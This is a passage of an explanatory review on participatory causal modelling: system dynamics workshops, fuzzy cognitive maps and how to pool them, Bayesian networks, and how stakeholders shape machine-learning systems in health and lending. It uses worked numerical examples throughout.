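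The next step is to list variables. In Albany, participants spent five minutes writing down as many as they could think of, then took turns reading them out. The facilitator asked what units each variable had, which is a quick way to find out what someone means by a word like "trust" or "access". Participants then voted on which variables were most important.

To turn the list into a diagram, the facilitator in Albany proposed two central quantities and asked what made each grow or shrink. This took about 90 minutes. At first the participants wanted to connect everything to everything else, so the facilitator asked them to be more selective. Ideas that did not fit still went on the board. Luna-Reyes and colleagues acknowledge that a facilitator who starts the diagram this way may steer the discussion too much.

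The product is a causal loop diagram, in which each arrow has a sign. A plus sign means that, other things being equal, a rise in the first variable raises the second and a fall lowers it. A minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. The lender's diagram has two loops:

average score → (+) loans granted → (+) borrowers → (+) payments made → (+) average score

average score → (+) loans granted → (+) borrowers → (+) defaults → (−) average score

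The first loop is reinforcing. A group with a higher average score gets more loans, makes more payments and so raises its score further. The second is balancing, because more loans also lead to more defaults, which lower the score. The number of minus signs in a loop determines its type. If the number is even or zero, a change comes back in the same direction and the loop is reinforcing. If it is odd, the change comes back reversed and the loop is balancing.

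The causal diagrams of missed appointments and illness in the previous section had no loops. Martin and colleagues chose system dynamics largely because it can represent loops. But a causal loop diagram does not show which loop is stronger, so nobody can tell from this one whether scores will rise or fall. It also does not clearly distinguish an amount from a rate. The number of borrowers can grow even if the lender grants fewer loans this year than last, as long as more people take out loans than pay them off or default.

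### From loops to a simulation

In a stock and flow model, stocks are quantities that accumulate, and flows are the rates that fill or drain them. In a bathtub, the water is the stock, and the flows run through the tap and the drain. In the lender's case, the stocks are the number of borrowers and the average score. New loans add to the number of borrowers, while repayments in full and defaults reduce it. Diagrams show a cloud where a flow enters or leaves the model, and whatever is in a cloud has no further effect on the results.

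Most participants have never seen such a model, so the modeller in Albany began with a small one on the group's own subject. It took about 20 minutes to present and was deliberately too simple, so that the group would object to it. Luna-Reyes and colleagues consider this kind of model a failure if the group accepts it.

The group can also help supply the model's numbers. Richardson and Andersen describe a two-day workshop in which twelve experts modelled the rapid growth of foster care in New York State. On the first evening, the modeller entered the group's diagram into simulation software while the facilitator worked with the group to choose the starting values and rates. The group saw the model run the next morning. The participants considered the workshop a great success, though there was little obvious follow-up for a year.

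Suppose the lender serves two groups, each with 300 applicants a year. Write B for the number of borrowers in a group and S for the group's average score:

loans granted = S − 500
loans paid off = 0.4 × B
defaults = 0.1 × B
B next year = B + loans granted − loans paid off − defaults
S next year = S + (0.2 × loans paid off) − (0.6 × defaults)

The higher-scoring group starts with 400 borrowers and a score of 700. In the first year, 200 people get loans, 160 pay theirs off and 40 default, so the number of borrowers stays at 400. The score rises by 32 points for the repayments and falls by 24 for the defaults, which brings it to 708. The lower-scoring group starts with 200 borrowers and a score of 600. In this group, 100 people get loans, 80 pay theirs off and 20 default, and the score rises to 604.

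Borrowers in the two groups are equally reliable in this model, with one in ten defaulting each year. The reinforcing loop is the stronger one in both groups because, for each borrower, repayments add 0.08 points a year to the group's average score and defaults take away 0.06. The higher-scoring group has twice as many borrowers, so its average rises faster and the gap between the groups widens from 100 points to about 120 in five years.

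### Adding a cause that a borrower knows

In this model, people whom the lender turns down stay in a cloud and affect nothing. A borrower in the workshop might object that when the lender refuses a relative, the relative asks the family for money instead. Borrowers who help are then short when their own payments fall due. The lender's records would show the missed payment but not the reason for it.

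This adds a third loop:

average score → (−) refusals → (+) money lent to relatives → (+) defaults → (−) average score

It has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing. With 300 applicants, the number of refusals is 300 − (S − 500), or 800 − S. Suppose that the proportion of borrowers who default each year is the number of refusals divided by 1,000:

defaults = (refusals ÷ 1,000) × B

The higher-scoring group has 100 refusals in the first year, so one borrower in ten defaults, as before. The lower-scoring group has 200 refusals, so one in five defaults. Its 80 repayments now add 16 points, but its 40 defaults take away 24. The table shows the average scores with and without the new cause.

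| Year | Higher group, original model | Lower group, original model | Higher group, with family lending | Lower group, with family lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 600 | 700 | 600 |
| 1 | 708 | 604 | 708 | 592 |
| 2 | 716 | 608 | 718 | 584 |
| 3 | 724 | 612 | 731 | 576 |
| 4 | 733 | 616 | 747 | 568 |
| 5 | 741 | 621 | 769 | 560 |

The lower-scoring group's score now falls instead of rising, and after five years the group has 116 borrowers instead of 225. The new equations have a tipping point at a score of about 667. A group's score rises if it starts above that point and falls if it starts below, even though both groups follow the same rules.

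The new cause also changes what the lender should do. Refusing 50 more people a year from the lower-scoring group would make the group's score fall by 14 points in the first year instead of 8, yet a lender might refuse more of them after seeing that the group's borrowers default at twice the rate. Approving 50 more would limit the fall to 2 points, assuming the additional borrowers were as reliable as the existing ones. In the other lending simulation by Martin and colleagues, easier loans hurt the group that was less likely to repay.

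A borrower could describe this mechanism but probably wouldn't know how strong it is, so the modeller should try other values. If the higher-scoring group still starts with one default in ten, the lower-scoring group's score falls only when the effect of additional refusals is more than a third as strong as assumed above. To investigate, the lender could ask a sample of borrowers whether they had lent money to relatives and check whether those who had were more likely to miss payments. If they were not, the modeller should probably remove the new arrow.

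### Taking the model back to the group

The modeller usually does much of the work between meetings, and the participants may not recognise the result. In Albany, the team dealt with this by projecting three pictures onto different walls: the diagram the group had drawn, the modeller's tidier version and the simulation model. They explained where each part of the earlier diagrams had gone and asked permission to continue with the new model. The group spent the rest of the meeting trying different values in the simulation. In Flanders, the researchers redrew each group's diagram on a computer between the two sessions, and participants in both municipalities suggested corrections and added variables.

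All this takes a lot of time. The Albany project involved only two four-hour modelling sessions, but the facilitation team put in 155 person-hours and the client group 68. *Identifying leverage points to sustain community-engaged research infrastructure in academic systems* warns that system dynamics can be slow and expensive and still produce a model that nobody can act on.

Many projects stop at the diagram, as the Flemish one did. *System dynamics modeling in public health* (Jinnett, Lounsbury and colleagues, 2025) introduces a collection of recent work in which three participatory projects produced causal loop diagrams and a fourth produced a stock and flow structure ready to quantify. Some projects go further. *System dynamics modelling to engage community stakeholders* describes three workshops in Portland on why residents were drinking less water and more sugary drinks, which began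 with graphs over time and went on to simulation models.

A diagram can be enough to find a missing cause. But the lender's diagram would have looked equally plausible whether the lower-scoring group's score was rising or falling.

### Trust and missed diagnoses

Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias*, went as far as building a simulation, which concerned the use of algorithms to help diagnose illness in Black and white Americans. The project grew out of a seventy-person workshop at the Data for Black Lives conference in January 2019. Eight of the attendees later joined at least one of four monthly video calls, though only one joined all four. These eight worked in fields such as education, public health, environmental justice and technology. The organisers did not record their race. Three organisers,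 one of them an expert on racial health disparities, built the model between calls.

The organisers had planned to model the algorithm's accuracy, but during the first call the participants changed the reference mode to the share of people with an illness who get effective treatment. The discussion led to the question "Where are the people?", because early versions of the model had contained little except data and an algorithm.

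In the final model, people with an unnamed illness wait for screening, receive a correct diagnosis or a false all-clear, and then get treatment or go without. Their trust in medical care affects whether they accept treatment and whether they come back if their symptoms get worse after an all-clear. Trust depends partly on two stocks of memory, one of successful treatments and one of deaths that people blame on poor care. Participants said from experience that people remember bad events longer, so the modellers made memories of deaths take twice as long to fade.

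The model has separate values for Black and white Americans. Black Americans start with less trust and more memories of deaths, to reflect abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Black Americans in the model also have less insurance and less access to treatment. The modellers used published data for these differences where they could find it.

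They ran the model for twenty years and introduced each policy in year five. Raising the screening rate by 15 per cent increased the share of Black Americans who got treatment by only about 2 per cent. More people got screened, but the algorithm still missed some of them, and their deaths added to the memories that reduce trust. A campaign to make people remember good experiences for eight years instead of five increased treatment slightly more over the same period, and increased trust much more. After another twenty years, the gain in treatment had reached 5 per cent.

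Collecting more data to train the algorithm also helped, but it exposed a problem with measuring accuracy. The algorithm appeared to be more accurate for Black patients, even though the modellers had made it less accurate for them. Black patients who were wrongly given the all-clear were less likely to come back, so fewer of the algorithm's mistakes were discovered.

For example, suppose that 100 Black and 100 white patients have the illness. The algorithm finds 70 of the Black patients and misses 30, of whom 10 come back. The hospital therefore knows of 80 cases, and the algorithm seems to have caught 88 per cent of them. The algorithm finds 80 of the white patients and misses 20, of whom 16 come back. The hospital therefore knows of 96 cases, and the algorithm seems to have caught 83 per cent of them.

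In the simulation, a policy of checking accuracy separately for each group worked less well than checking the average, even though it sounds fairer. This was because data collection for Black patients stopped as soon as the algorithm's apparent accuracy for them was acceptable.

Kuhlberg and colleagues did not validate the model against history. They chose starting values that kept it in balance, because an unnamed illness has no past trend to reproduce. They say the results are sensitive to how they modelled trust. The small policy effects are therefore not forecasts. The modellers also assumed from the start that trust and access limit treatment, so a better algorithm alone was likely to achieve little.

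The misleading accuracy figures are the more useful finding, because a difference between groups in how often patients come back is enough to produce them. A hospital could check for this by following up a random sample of patients from each group who were given an all-clear.

### A map of poverty in Baltimore

Kuhlberg and colleagues worked with a small group whose membership changed. Shaikh, Jeelani and colleagues (2023), in *Centering and collaborating with community knowledge systems*, worked with one person to map persistent poverty among African Americans in inner-city Baltimore. They wanted a "knowledge-bearer", who knows the lives of people in a community, and a "knowledge-interpreter", who can also explain those lives to outside researchers. They searched the internet and found one man who could do both. He had been associate director of an institute for urban health at a large academic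 centre in the city and had conducted hundreds of interviews and focus groups over several decades.

The project was so small partly because American law generally requires federal agencies to get approval before they collect information from ten or more people. This makes it hard for policymakers to consult a community quickly.

The work took seven sessions. The researchers asked the knowledge-bearer to write up to five vignettes about fictional people, each representing part of the community. A facilitator asked questions to fill out the stories, using one framework about discrimination and its effects and another about a community's resources. Together they identified the causes in each story and linked them in a map. One set of links ran from redlining, the old practice of denying mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, to the schools and jobs in those neighbourhoods today. The map also included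 strengths, such as neighbours who look after each other's children.

The researchers then searched Google Scholar for each linked pair of causes. If they found a study that supported the link, they cited it, and sometimes they added further causes or intermediate steps. This helps check whether anyone else has found the same relationship, but it is a weak test of the map because searching for two linked terms tends to turn up studies that connect them. The published method also has no rule for removing a link that lacks support or that other studies contradict.

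The project did not include a simulation, but the researchers planned to turn the map into an agent-based model, which simulates many individuals who follow rules and affect one another. Without such a model, the map cannot show which causes matter most or what would happen if a policy changed.

Relying on one well-informed person made the project fast, and his years of interviews gave him a wider view than most residents would have. But he was also a professional researcher, and the people he had interviewed couldn't correct the map. The researchers sensibly looked for someone who could reflect on his own biases, but that doesn't replace a second opinion. Two residents drawing their own maps would probably have disagreed about some of the arrows.

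## How are individual causal maps combined into one model?

When people draw a diagram together, the most confident speaker may decide where an arrow goes. Researchers can avoid this by asking each person to draw a map alone and then combining the maps arithmetically. They often use fuzzy cognitive maps, which the electrical engineer Bart Kosko introduced in 1986. A fuzzy cognitive map looks like a causal loop diagram, but each arrow has a number from −1 to 1 instead of just a plus or minus sign, to show how strong the effect is.

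In *Ecosystems in the Mind*, Özesmi describes collecting 31 causal maps about the Kizilirmak Delta, a Turkish wetland where the government wanted a national park and villagers opposed it. In most interviews, people listed the factors that mattered, drew arrows between them and gave each arrow a strength, either as a number or as strong, medium or low.

The strengths assigned to causal links are the least reliable part of the maps. Osoba and Kosko (2019), in *Beyond DAGs*, note that the same expert may give different numbers on different days, and that experts agree more readily on the signs of links. Some people refuse to assign strengths at all. Sarmiento, Cockcroft and colleagues (2024), in *Fuzzy cognitive mapping in participatory research and decision making*, review 25 projects and report that many Indigenous participants insisted that every factor was equally important.

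### A map worked by hand

Suppose a patient at the clinic with the missed appointments draws a map with four factors. Hard journeys lead to missed appointments, which leave illness untreated. Staff tell off patients who miss appointments, which lowers trust in the clinic, and patients with less trust miss more appointments. The map becomes a matrix, with causes in the rows and effects in the columns:

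| | Hard journeys | Missed appointments | Untreated illness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard journeys | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed appointments | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Untreated illness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Each factor also has a level of activation between 0 and 1. To update a factor, the modeller multiplies the level of each of its causes by the weight of the arrow, adds up the results and squeezes the total back into the range from 0 to 1:

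x_j(t+1) = f(sum over all i of x_i(t) × w_ij), where f(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here x_j(t) is the level of factor j at step t, and w_ij is the weight of the arrow from i to j. Some versions also add the factor's own current level inside the brackets.

The clinic wants to know what a free minibus would do. The modeller holds hard journeys at 1 in one run, to represent the present, and at 0 in another, to represent the minibus. The other factors start at 1. The first step of the first run is:

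missed appointments = f(0.8 × 1 − 0.5 × 1) = f(0.3) = 0.574
untreated illness = f(0.6 × 1) = 0.646
trust = f(−0.5 × 1) = 0.378

The modeller feeds these levels back in and repeats the calculation until they stop changing.

| Step | Missed appointments, no minibus | Untreated illness, no minibus | Trust, no minibus | Missed appointments, minibus | Untreated illness, minibus | Trust, minibus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
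| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.646 | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.646 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.648 | 0.585 | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.556 | 0.453 |
| 3 | 0.642 | 0.596 | 0.420 | 0.444 | 0.568 | 0.444 |
| Settled | 0.643 | 0.595 | 0.420 | 0.445 | 0.566 | 0.445 |

According to this patient's map, the minibus would reduce missed appointments a good deal and untreated illness slightly. It would also raise trust a little because staff would have fewer patients to tell off, although the map has no arrow from journeys to trust.

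The figure of 0.643 depends on the curve f, which the modeller chose, so it does not mean that patients miss 64 per cent of their appointments. With a steeper curve, which multiplies every total by three before squeezing it, the minibus would cut missed appointments by 0.52 instead of 0.20. Nothing the patient said favours one curve over the other. Both curves give the same directions of change, which are the safer part of the result. *Participatory Development and Analysis of a Fuzzy Cognitive Map* calls such models "semi-quantitative" because their values only have meaning relative to each other.

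A map may also never settle. In Osoba and Kosko's example of dolphins and a shark, where every factor is either on or off, the "prediction" is a repeating cycle: the shark appears, the dolphins bunch together and flee, they tire, they rest, and their resting attracts the shark again.

Some researchers avoid the simulation. *A Web-based Tool for Identifying Strategic Intervention Points in Complex Systems* (2016) analyses only which factors connect to which, so that an arbitrary curve cannot create patterns the participants never described. In *Four analysis moments for fuzzy cognitive mapping in participatory research*, Sarmiento, Dion and colleagues (2024) look for the strongest path from each cause to the outcome, using two rules. One gives a path the strength of its weakest arrow, so the path from hard journeys to untreated illness would score 0.6. The other multiplies the strengths of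 the arrows, which gives 0.48.

### Deciding that two factors are the same

Before combining maps, somebody has to decide which factors match. If one person writes "buses" and another writes "getting there" for the same factor, a computer will treat them as different factors.

Sarmiento, Dion and colleagues line up the factors from different maps in a table and give each row a standard label. Two groups of traditional midwives in Guerrero, Mexico, had mapped what protects mothers' health. One group wrote "healthcare centres available" and the other wrote "hospital available", and combining these loses little. But the table also matches "the woman is able to give birth at home" with a good delivery, which the other group described as healthy pains, less blood loss and fast healing. This match loses a distinction, because a woman could have a good delivery in a hospital without being able to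 give birth at home.

The people who drew the maps are the best judges of what their words mean, as Sarmiento, Dion and colleagues say, but it is not always practical to bring them back. In northern Nigeria, 52 groups drew maps of why women have births close together. The local research team sorted the factors into categories and later visited the communities to check the results.

### A cause that two people in twenty know about

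Once the factors match, modellers usually average the matrices. If someone's map lacks a factor, the modeller adds a row and a column of zeros for it. Osoba and Kosko interpret these zeros as implying that the factor has no causal relevance. But a person may also leave out a factor because they have never come across it.

Suppose eighteen staff, who drive to work, and two patients, who take the bus, each draw a causal map of the clinic. They agree on every link except the one from hard journeys to missed appointments. Both patients give it a weight of 0.8, and none of the staff draw it. The table shows the link's pooled weight under four rules, and how much the minibus reduces missed appointments in each resulting model.

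| Way of combining the maps | Weight of the link | Effect of the minibus on missed appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all twenty | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Average staff and patients separately, then average the two results | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Average over the people who named the link | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Keep the staff and patient maps apart | 0 and 0.80 | none and −0.20 |

Averaging over everyone shrinks the effect to a tenth of what the patients described. Researchers might then drop the link, because large maps are hard to read and often only the strongest links are shown. The Nigerian team, for example, limited its summary maps to the five strongest causes. In that case, the clinic's model would leave out the buses even though the clinic had consulted the people who knew about them.

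The median would be worse than the mean here, because the median of eighteen zeros and two 0.8s is zero. Sarmiento, Dion and colleagues have tried counting how often people draw a link instead of asking them for weights. This has a similar problem, because a strong cause looks weak when few people know about it.

Averaging by group preserves the link only because the patients are a small group that gets half the weight. If the twenty people formed four groups of five, and two members of one group named the link, that group's average would be 0.32 and the average of the four groups would be 0.08 again. Whoever defines the groups therefore decides how much each person counts. Giving groups equal weight can still be reasonable, because *Do social identity and cognitive diversity correlate in environmental stakeholders?* found that people in the same social group tended to think alike and that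 different groups thought differently. So the eighteenth member of staff probably adds less new information than the second patient.

Averaging also loses information when people disagree about a link's sign. If ten people give a link 0.8 and ten give it −0.8, the average is zero, the same as for a link that nobody drew. Modellers can avoid this by keeping positive and negative weights in separate matrices.

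### The case for averaging

Averaging also reduces errors. Suppose that a link has a true strength and that each person's estimate is off by about 0.4, too high as often as too low. If the errors are independent, the average is typically off by 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of people, which is about 0.28 for two people and 0.09 for twenty. Osoba and Kosko make this argument using the law of large numbers, under which the average of a random sample approaches the population average as the sample grows.

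Pooling can also add knowledge, because each person may know about factors that the others have missed. But a rule that averages only over the people who named a link keeps that link at full strength even if only one person named it. If each of the twenty people drew one mistaken arrow that nobody else drew, the pooled map would contain twenty mistakes, each at the strength its author gave it. Averaging over everyone would reduce each mistake to a twentieth of that strength.

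This is a good defence against random error. But the law of large numbers only guarantees that the sample average approaches the population's average belief. If one person in ten takes the bus and the rest have never thought about it, a survey of a million people will still put the link at about 0.08. LMU's *How groups make good decisions* similarly notes that the median works best when people are knowledgeable and judge independently. In practice, people often rely on similar information.

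Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026), in *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, instead give more weight to experts whose predictions differ from the pooled ones. They made seven artificial experts by randomly altering a published map of stroke risk. The pooled map wrongly predicted that ageing brought no risk of stroke. After they gave one expert half the total weight, the map predicted a persistent risk.

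This is hard to interpret. The alterations reversed about a tenth of the links and deleted another tenth, so the artificial experts disagreed because of random noise. The method gives more weight to experts who disagree, whatever the reason, so a confused patient would count for more, as would one who knows about the buses. Adigun and colleagues suggest that scoring each expert's credibility could reduce the confused patient's influence, but someone would have to assign the scores.

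An easier option for the clinic is to ask the staff about the patients' link. After the first round, a researcher could record whether each of them thinks it is weak, thinks it does not exist or does not know. If six gave it 0.2 and twelve did not know, the average over the eight people with an opinion would be 0.35. People who did not know would no longer be counted as disagreeing, though the strength of the link would still be unsettled. Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2021) tested pooled maps against a fishery model in *The diversity bonus in pooling local knowledge about complex problems* and also concluded that diverse groups need a suitable way of combining what they know.

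### Keeping rival maps apart

Researchers can compare maps without merging them into one. Sarmiento, Dion and colleagues compared published research with the views of family physicians and birth companions on why recent immigrant women in Canada went without the care they needed after giving birth. The table shows four of the causes and how strong each one's influence is, including indirect paths. The last column adds a simple average.

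| Cause | Published research | Family physicians | Birth companions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Poor relationship with provider | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Lack of multi-disciplinary teams | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Communication misunderstandings | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.20 |

The average hides the birth companions' view that a poor relationship matters more than a Caesarean. It also treats a lack of published findings as evidence of no effect. The numbers are not robust, because the project had only five participants.

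In Nigeria, most of the women's groups named coerced sex as an important cause of short intervals between births, but few of the men's groups did. A pooled map would hide that difference, which a health worker needs to know about when planning what to discuss with couples.

Özesmi analysed the groups' maps from the Turkish delta separately and then added them all together with equal weight. Keeping animals was the most central factor in the villagers' map but was not among the top twelve for government officials or conservation organisations. The officials' map predicted that strong policies and protection would help both wildlife and livelihoods, while the villagers' map predicted that strong policies would help fish and livestock but harm livelihoods.

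In the combined map, fish and livestock stayed near zero whatever policy Özesmi tried, because they received so many negative influences. Özesmi added the weights without dividing by the number of maps, which may have contributed. Many modest negative weights then add up to a large negative total, which the curve converts to a value near zero. Özesmi cites the management researcher Colin Eden, who warned that a combined map "does not belong to anyone". That warning fits this result, which neither the villagers nor the officials had predicted.

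A combined map is still useful as a starting point for discussion if the original maps are kept. *Integrating problem structuring methods with formal design theory* (2024) describes a groundwater project in Tunisia where researchers merged individual maps to emphasise what people had in common, since these people were not yet in open conflict. The researchers kept a record of every factor from the individual maps and later used them all when developing policies.

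### Probabilities in place of weights

People can also give their judgements as probabilities in a Bayesian network, a causal diagram in which each factor has a table of probabilities, one for every combination of its causes' values. For the clinic, participants would estimate how often patients miss appointments when the journey is hard and trust is low, when the journey is hard and trust is high, and so on. Two yes-or-no causes require four estimates, and five require 32.

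In return, the answers have real units, so the clinic can check by counting whether, for example, half the patients with hard journeys miss their appointments. A Bayesian network can also be used to work backwards from a missed appointment to the probability that the journey was hard. Osoba and Kosko, who favour fuzzy cognitive maps, concede that their maps do not do this easily.

Averaging can still hide what the patients know. Suppose the two patients say that people miss 50 per cent of appointments when the journey is hard and 10 per cent otherwise, while the eighteen staff say 10 per cent in both cases. The pooled estimate for hard journeys is then only 14 per cent. But the staff had to answer the question, so no missing answer has been counted as an opinion.

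The main drawback of a Bayesian network is that it does not normally allow loops. It could show missed appointments affecting trust or trust affecting missed appointments, but not both. This also makes networks harder to combine. If one person thinks that missed appointments cause illness and another thinks that illness causes missed appointments, each can draw a valid network, but combining them creates a loop. A fuzzy cognitive map would keep both arrows. The builders of a Bayesian network have to choose one before they can pool any probabilities, so the disagreement has to be discussed again.

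Modellers can work around the ban on loops by giving each factor a separate copy for each month. Missed appointments in March can then lower trust in April, which leads to more missed appointments in May. But participants would have to estimate how much one month's trust affects the next month's attendance, and most patients would find that much harder than saying that being told off made them less likely to come back.

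## How does stakeholders' knowledge enter a machine-learning system?

A causal map has no effect on a machine-learning system until somebody uses it to change the trained model or the rule that turns the model's predictions into decisions. The most direct way would be to give the map to a statistical method that estimates causal effects from data, but many of these methods, like Bayesian networks, don't allow loops. Other projects have done without a map and let people influence one of the choices made in building a system, such as what it should predict or how to label its examples.

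### Diagrams with loops

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, count directed acyclic graphs, which are causal diagrams without loops, among the three major frameworks for causal questions. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) explains that the lack of loops lets statisticians multiply simpler probabilities together, as with the clinic's diagrams of missed appointments, illness and unemployment. If unemployment also caused missed appointments in the first of those diagrams, every factor would depend on another and the product would have no first term.

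In *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, Lam applies such a graph to lending. In the graph, race or gender affects creditworthiness, which affects the applicant's recorded income and credit history. The model bases its decision on those records. That decision and the applicant's creditworthiness both affect whether the applicant defaults. A default also goes into the credit history that the next lender sees, but the graph can't show this because an arrow back to credit history would create a loop. Lam draws a separate causal loop diagram to show how gaps between groups persist.

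Hovmand, O'Donnell and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Unavoidable A Priori*, try to join the two traditions. They put system dynamics into the same equations as structural equation modelling, a statistical method for estimating links between variables, including variables that nobody can observe directly. In simplified form, the equations have three parts:

change in each stock = a function of the other variables
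each other variable = a function of the stocks and of variables earlier in the list
each record = λ × (the true value, θ earlier) + error

Here λ is how strongly a record reflects the true value, and θ is how long it takes to do so.

The second line rules out loops within a single moment. System dynamics requires every loop to pass through at least one stock, so a modeller can order the remaining variables so that each depends only on the stocks and on variables earlier in the list. In the lender's model, this year's average score affects this year's defaults, but those defaults don't lower the average score until next year.

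The third line is useful for workshops because participants often name causes that are hard to measure, such as trust. A clinic might learn about trust only from a yearly survey, which is late and imprecise, and the equation allows for both problems. But something in the records still has to reflect trust, or modellers cannot estimate the strength of its effects from the data.

A group's causal loop diagram would still need work before it fitted these equations, because there are often many ways to turn such a diagram into stocks and flows. Infinitely many feedback models can also fit the same observations, and *What is System Dynamics Modeling?* (2023) lists how to validate a model's causal structure as an open question in the field. Hovmand and colleagues' examples include a model of population growth and a hypothetical vaccination programme, but no trained machine-learning system. They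 want to use the framework to generate artificial systems with known causes and compare different methods' results on them.

Researchers have also combined simulation and machine learning in other ways. Kuşpınar, Emeç and Erkayman's *Integration of System Dynamics and Machine Learning* reviews 58 studies published between 2001 and 2026. In 21, machine learning mainly helped the simulation by estimating its numbers, searching for good policies or proposing its structure. In the other 37, the two worked as coupled parts of a larger model. The review sorts studies by technique, so it does not show how many started from a structure drawn by the people affected. Researchers working on public services have also trained machine-learning models on synthetic data from simulations of agreed rules.

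### Purpose and inputs

People can influence a system without any of this mathematics if they take part early enough to change its purpose. *Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design* (Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with eleven people who live with heart failure, which was part of a European project to develop a tool that predicts cardiovascular risk. Doctors could use it to decide, for example, whether someone in an emergency department can safely go home. The patients took an online course and attended a webinar, then met for two days and finished by designing their own ideal tool.

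The participants worked in two groups, and both turned a tool for doctors into one for patients. They wanted it to consider the whole person as well as the measurements that doctors take in an emergency. It should describe risk in words and suggest next steps instead of giving a number, and it should give no prediction when it could not make a reliable one. Patients should be able to choose how much explanation they saw. Because the tool would tell patients about their own risk of death, the participants also added emotional safeguards.

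Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues conclude that a purely technical process would have missed these specifications, but they did not run one for comparison. The agreement between the groups is also weaker evidence because both had the same preparation and did activities based on the same guideline for trustworthy AI. Still, the patients changed who the tool was for, which they could hardly have done if the researchers had only asked them to comment on a finished screen.

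New inputs can add a cause that the builders overlooked, such as whether a patient has anyone at home to help. But if past records lack this information, the hospital would have to start recording it and wait to see what happens to the patients. More inputs can make a model worse if its target is a bad proxy, as when arrests are used to measure crime.

When the study appeared in August 2026, the designs had not yet been used in the project. The patients warned that funding and rules often stop such ideas from reaching the final tool. *FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and Ashok, 2023) proposes that developers document how they collected stakeholders' input and what they did with it. Such a log would let the eleven patients check which of their requests were kept.

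### Patients' reports as the target

Changing the target can correct a model even if the inputs stay the same, as it did for the health-care cost score. A 2021 study of knee pain is an early example of a new target that came from patients. Doctors usually grade knee osteoarthritis from an X-ray on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. According to Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, patients on low incomes report more pain than others with the same grade, and so fail to qualify for knee replacements and more often get risky opioid painkillers. Some people had wondered whether the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress.

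*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes a neural network that Jure Leskovec and colleagues from Stanford, Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley trained to predict patients' reported pain from their knee X-rays. The data came from a long-running American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers trained the network on 2,877 participants and tested it on another 1,295. The target was each knee's score on a standard pain questionnaire, but during training the network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists look for.

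The researchers then calculated how much of the difference in pain between Black and white patients each measure of severity accounted for. The doctors' grade accounted for 9 per cent and the network's score for 43 per cent. If Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average, the gap would be 9.1 points among patients with the same grade and 5.7 points among patients with the same network score. The X-rays therefore contained signs of pain that the standard grade missed. The result also depended on the racial and economic diversity of the patients in the training data.

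The researchers used patients' answers to a questionnaire but did not involve patients in the design. Nobody asked patients what caused their pain or what a better score should be used for. So first-hand knowledge can improve a model without participation, as long as someone has already collected it in a usable form and the builders think to use it.

Reported pain has its own biases. Berger and Baria (2022), in *Assessing Pain Research*, explain that people remember pain differently from how they felt it, and that culture affects how they report it. Numerical scales also treat pain as if it rose in even steps, which it does not. Some patients have an incentive to report more pain to qualify for treatment. That incentive could get stronger if hospitals used the network to choose patients for surgery and retrained it on later questionnaires.

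An X-ray also cannot show causes outside the knee. According to a report on the study, summarised by UNC School of Medicine, psychological and social factors matter too, including stress from racism. The unexplained 57 per cent of the gap could come from such factors, from errors in the pain scores or from damage the network did not detect.

### Labels from people with experience

When the target is a category that somebody has to judge, the people who label the data decide what it means. *Identifying schizophrenia stigma on Twitter* (Jilka, Odoi and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier built to find tweets that stigmatise people with schizophrenia. Two researchers who had used mental health services labelled 746 tweets and judged 299 of them stigmatising. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

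A young people's mental health advisory group helped choose how to judge the models. Its members were more worried about missing a stigmatising tweet than flagging a harmless one, so the researchers looked for the model with the fewest misses. They trained eight models on 80 per cent of the tweets and tested them on the rest. The best model missed 3 of about 60 stigmatising tweets, while its closest rival missed 11. The rival was slightly better on a standard measure of how well a model separates two classes, so a team relying on that measure would have chosen a different model.

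The model did less well on new tweets. Two pairs of service-user researchers checked it, each pair using a different batch. Agreement with the model was 0.65 and 0.63 for the first pair, but 0.31 and 0.49 for the second. In another check, a service-user researcher judged 51 per cent of 797 tweets stigmatising. The model flagged 42 per cent and missed 102 of the tweets the researcher had judged stigmatising, or about a quarter, a much higher rate than 3 in 60. Misses were the error that the advisory group most wanted to avoid.

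Jilka and colleagues contrast their model's 91 per cent accuracy in the first test with 64 per cent in an earlier study, where a clinician and a student labelled the tweets. They say the gap highlights the importance of involving service users. But the earlier model used a different set of tweets and had to sort them into eight themes, including stigma, so the comparison does not show what difference the labellers made.

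When affected people label the data, they can correct a definition that outsiders got wrong, but their labels cannot supply information that the model never receives, such as who wrote a tweet and whether they were joking with a friend. This approach also gives the few labellers a great deal of influence. Jilka and colleagues acknowledge that a tweet may seem stigmatising to one person and not to another, and recommend using more labellers from more varied backgrounds.

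### Decision rules learned from participants

Even with good information about where hunger is worst, a food charity may still have to decide whether to send a donation there or to a closer pantry. This is mostly a question of values, though people's answers depend on what they know about the pantries. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues developed WeBuildAI, published in 2019, to let the people involved write the rule for such decisions.

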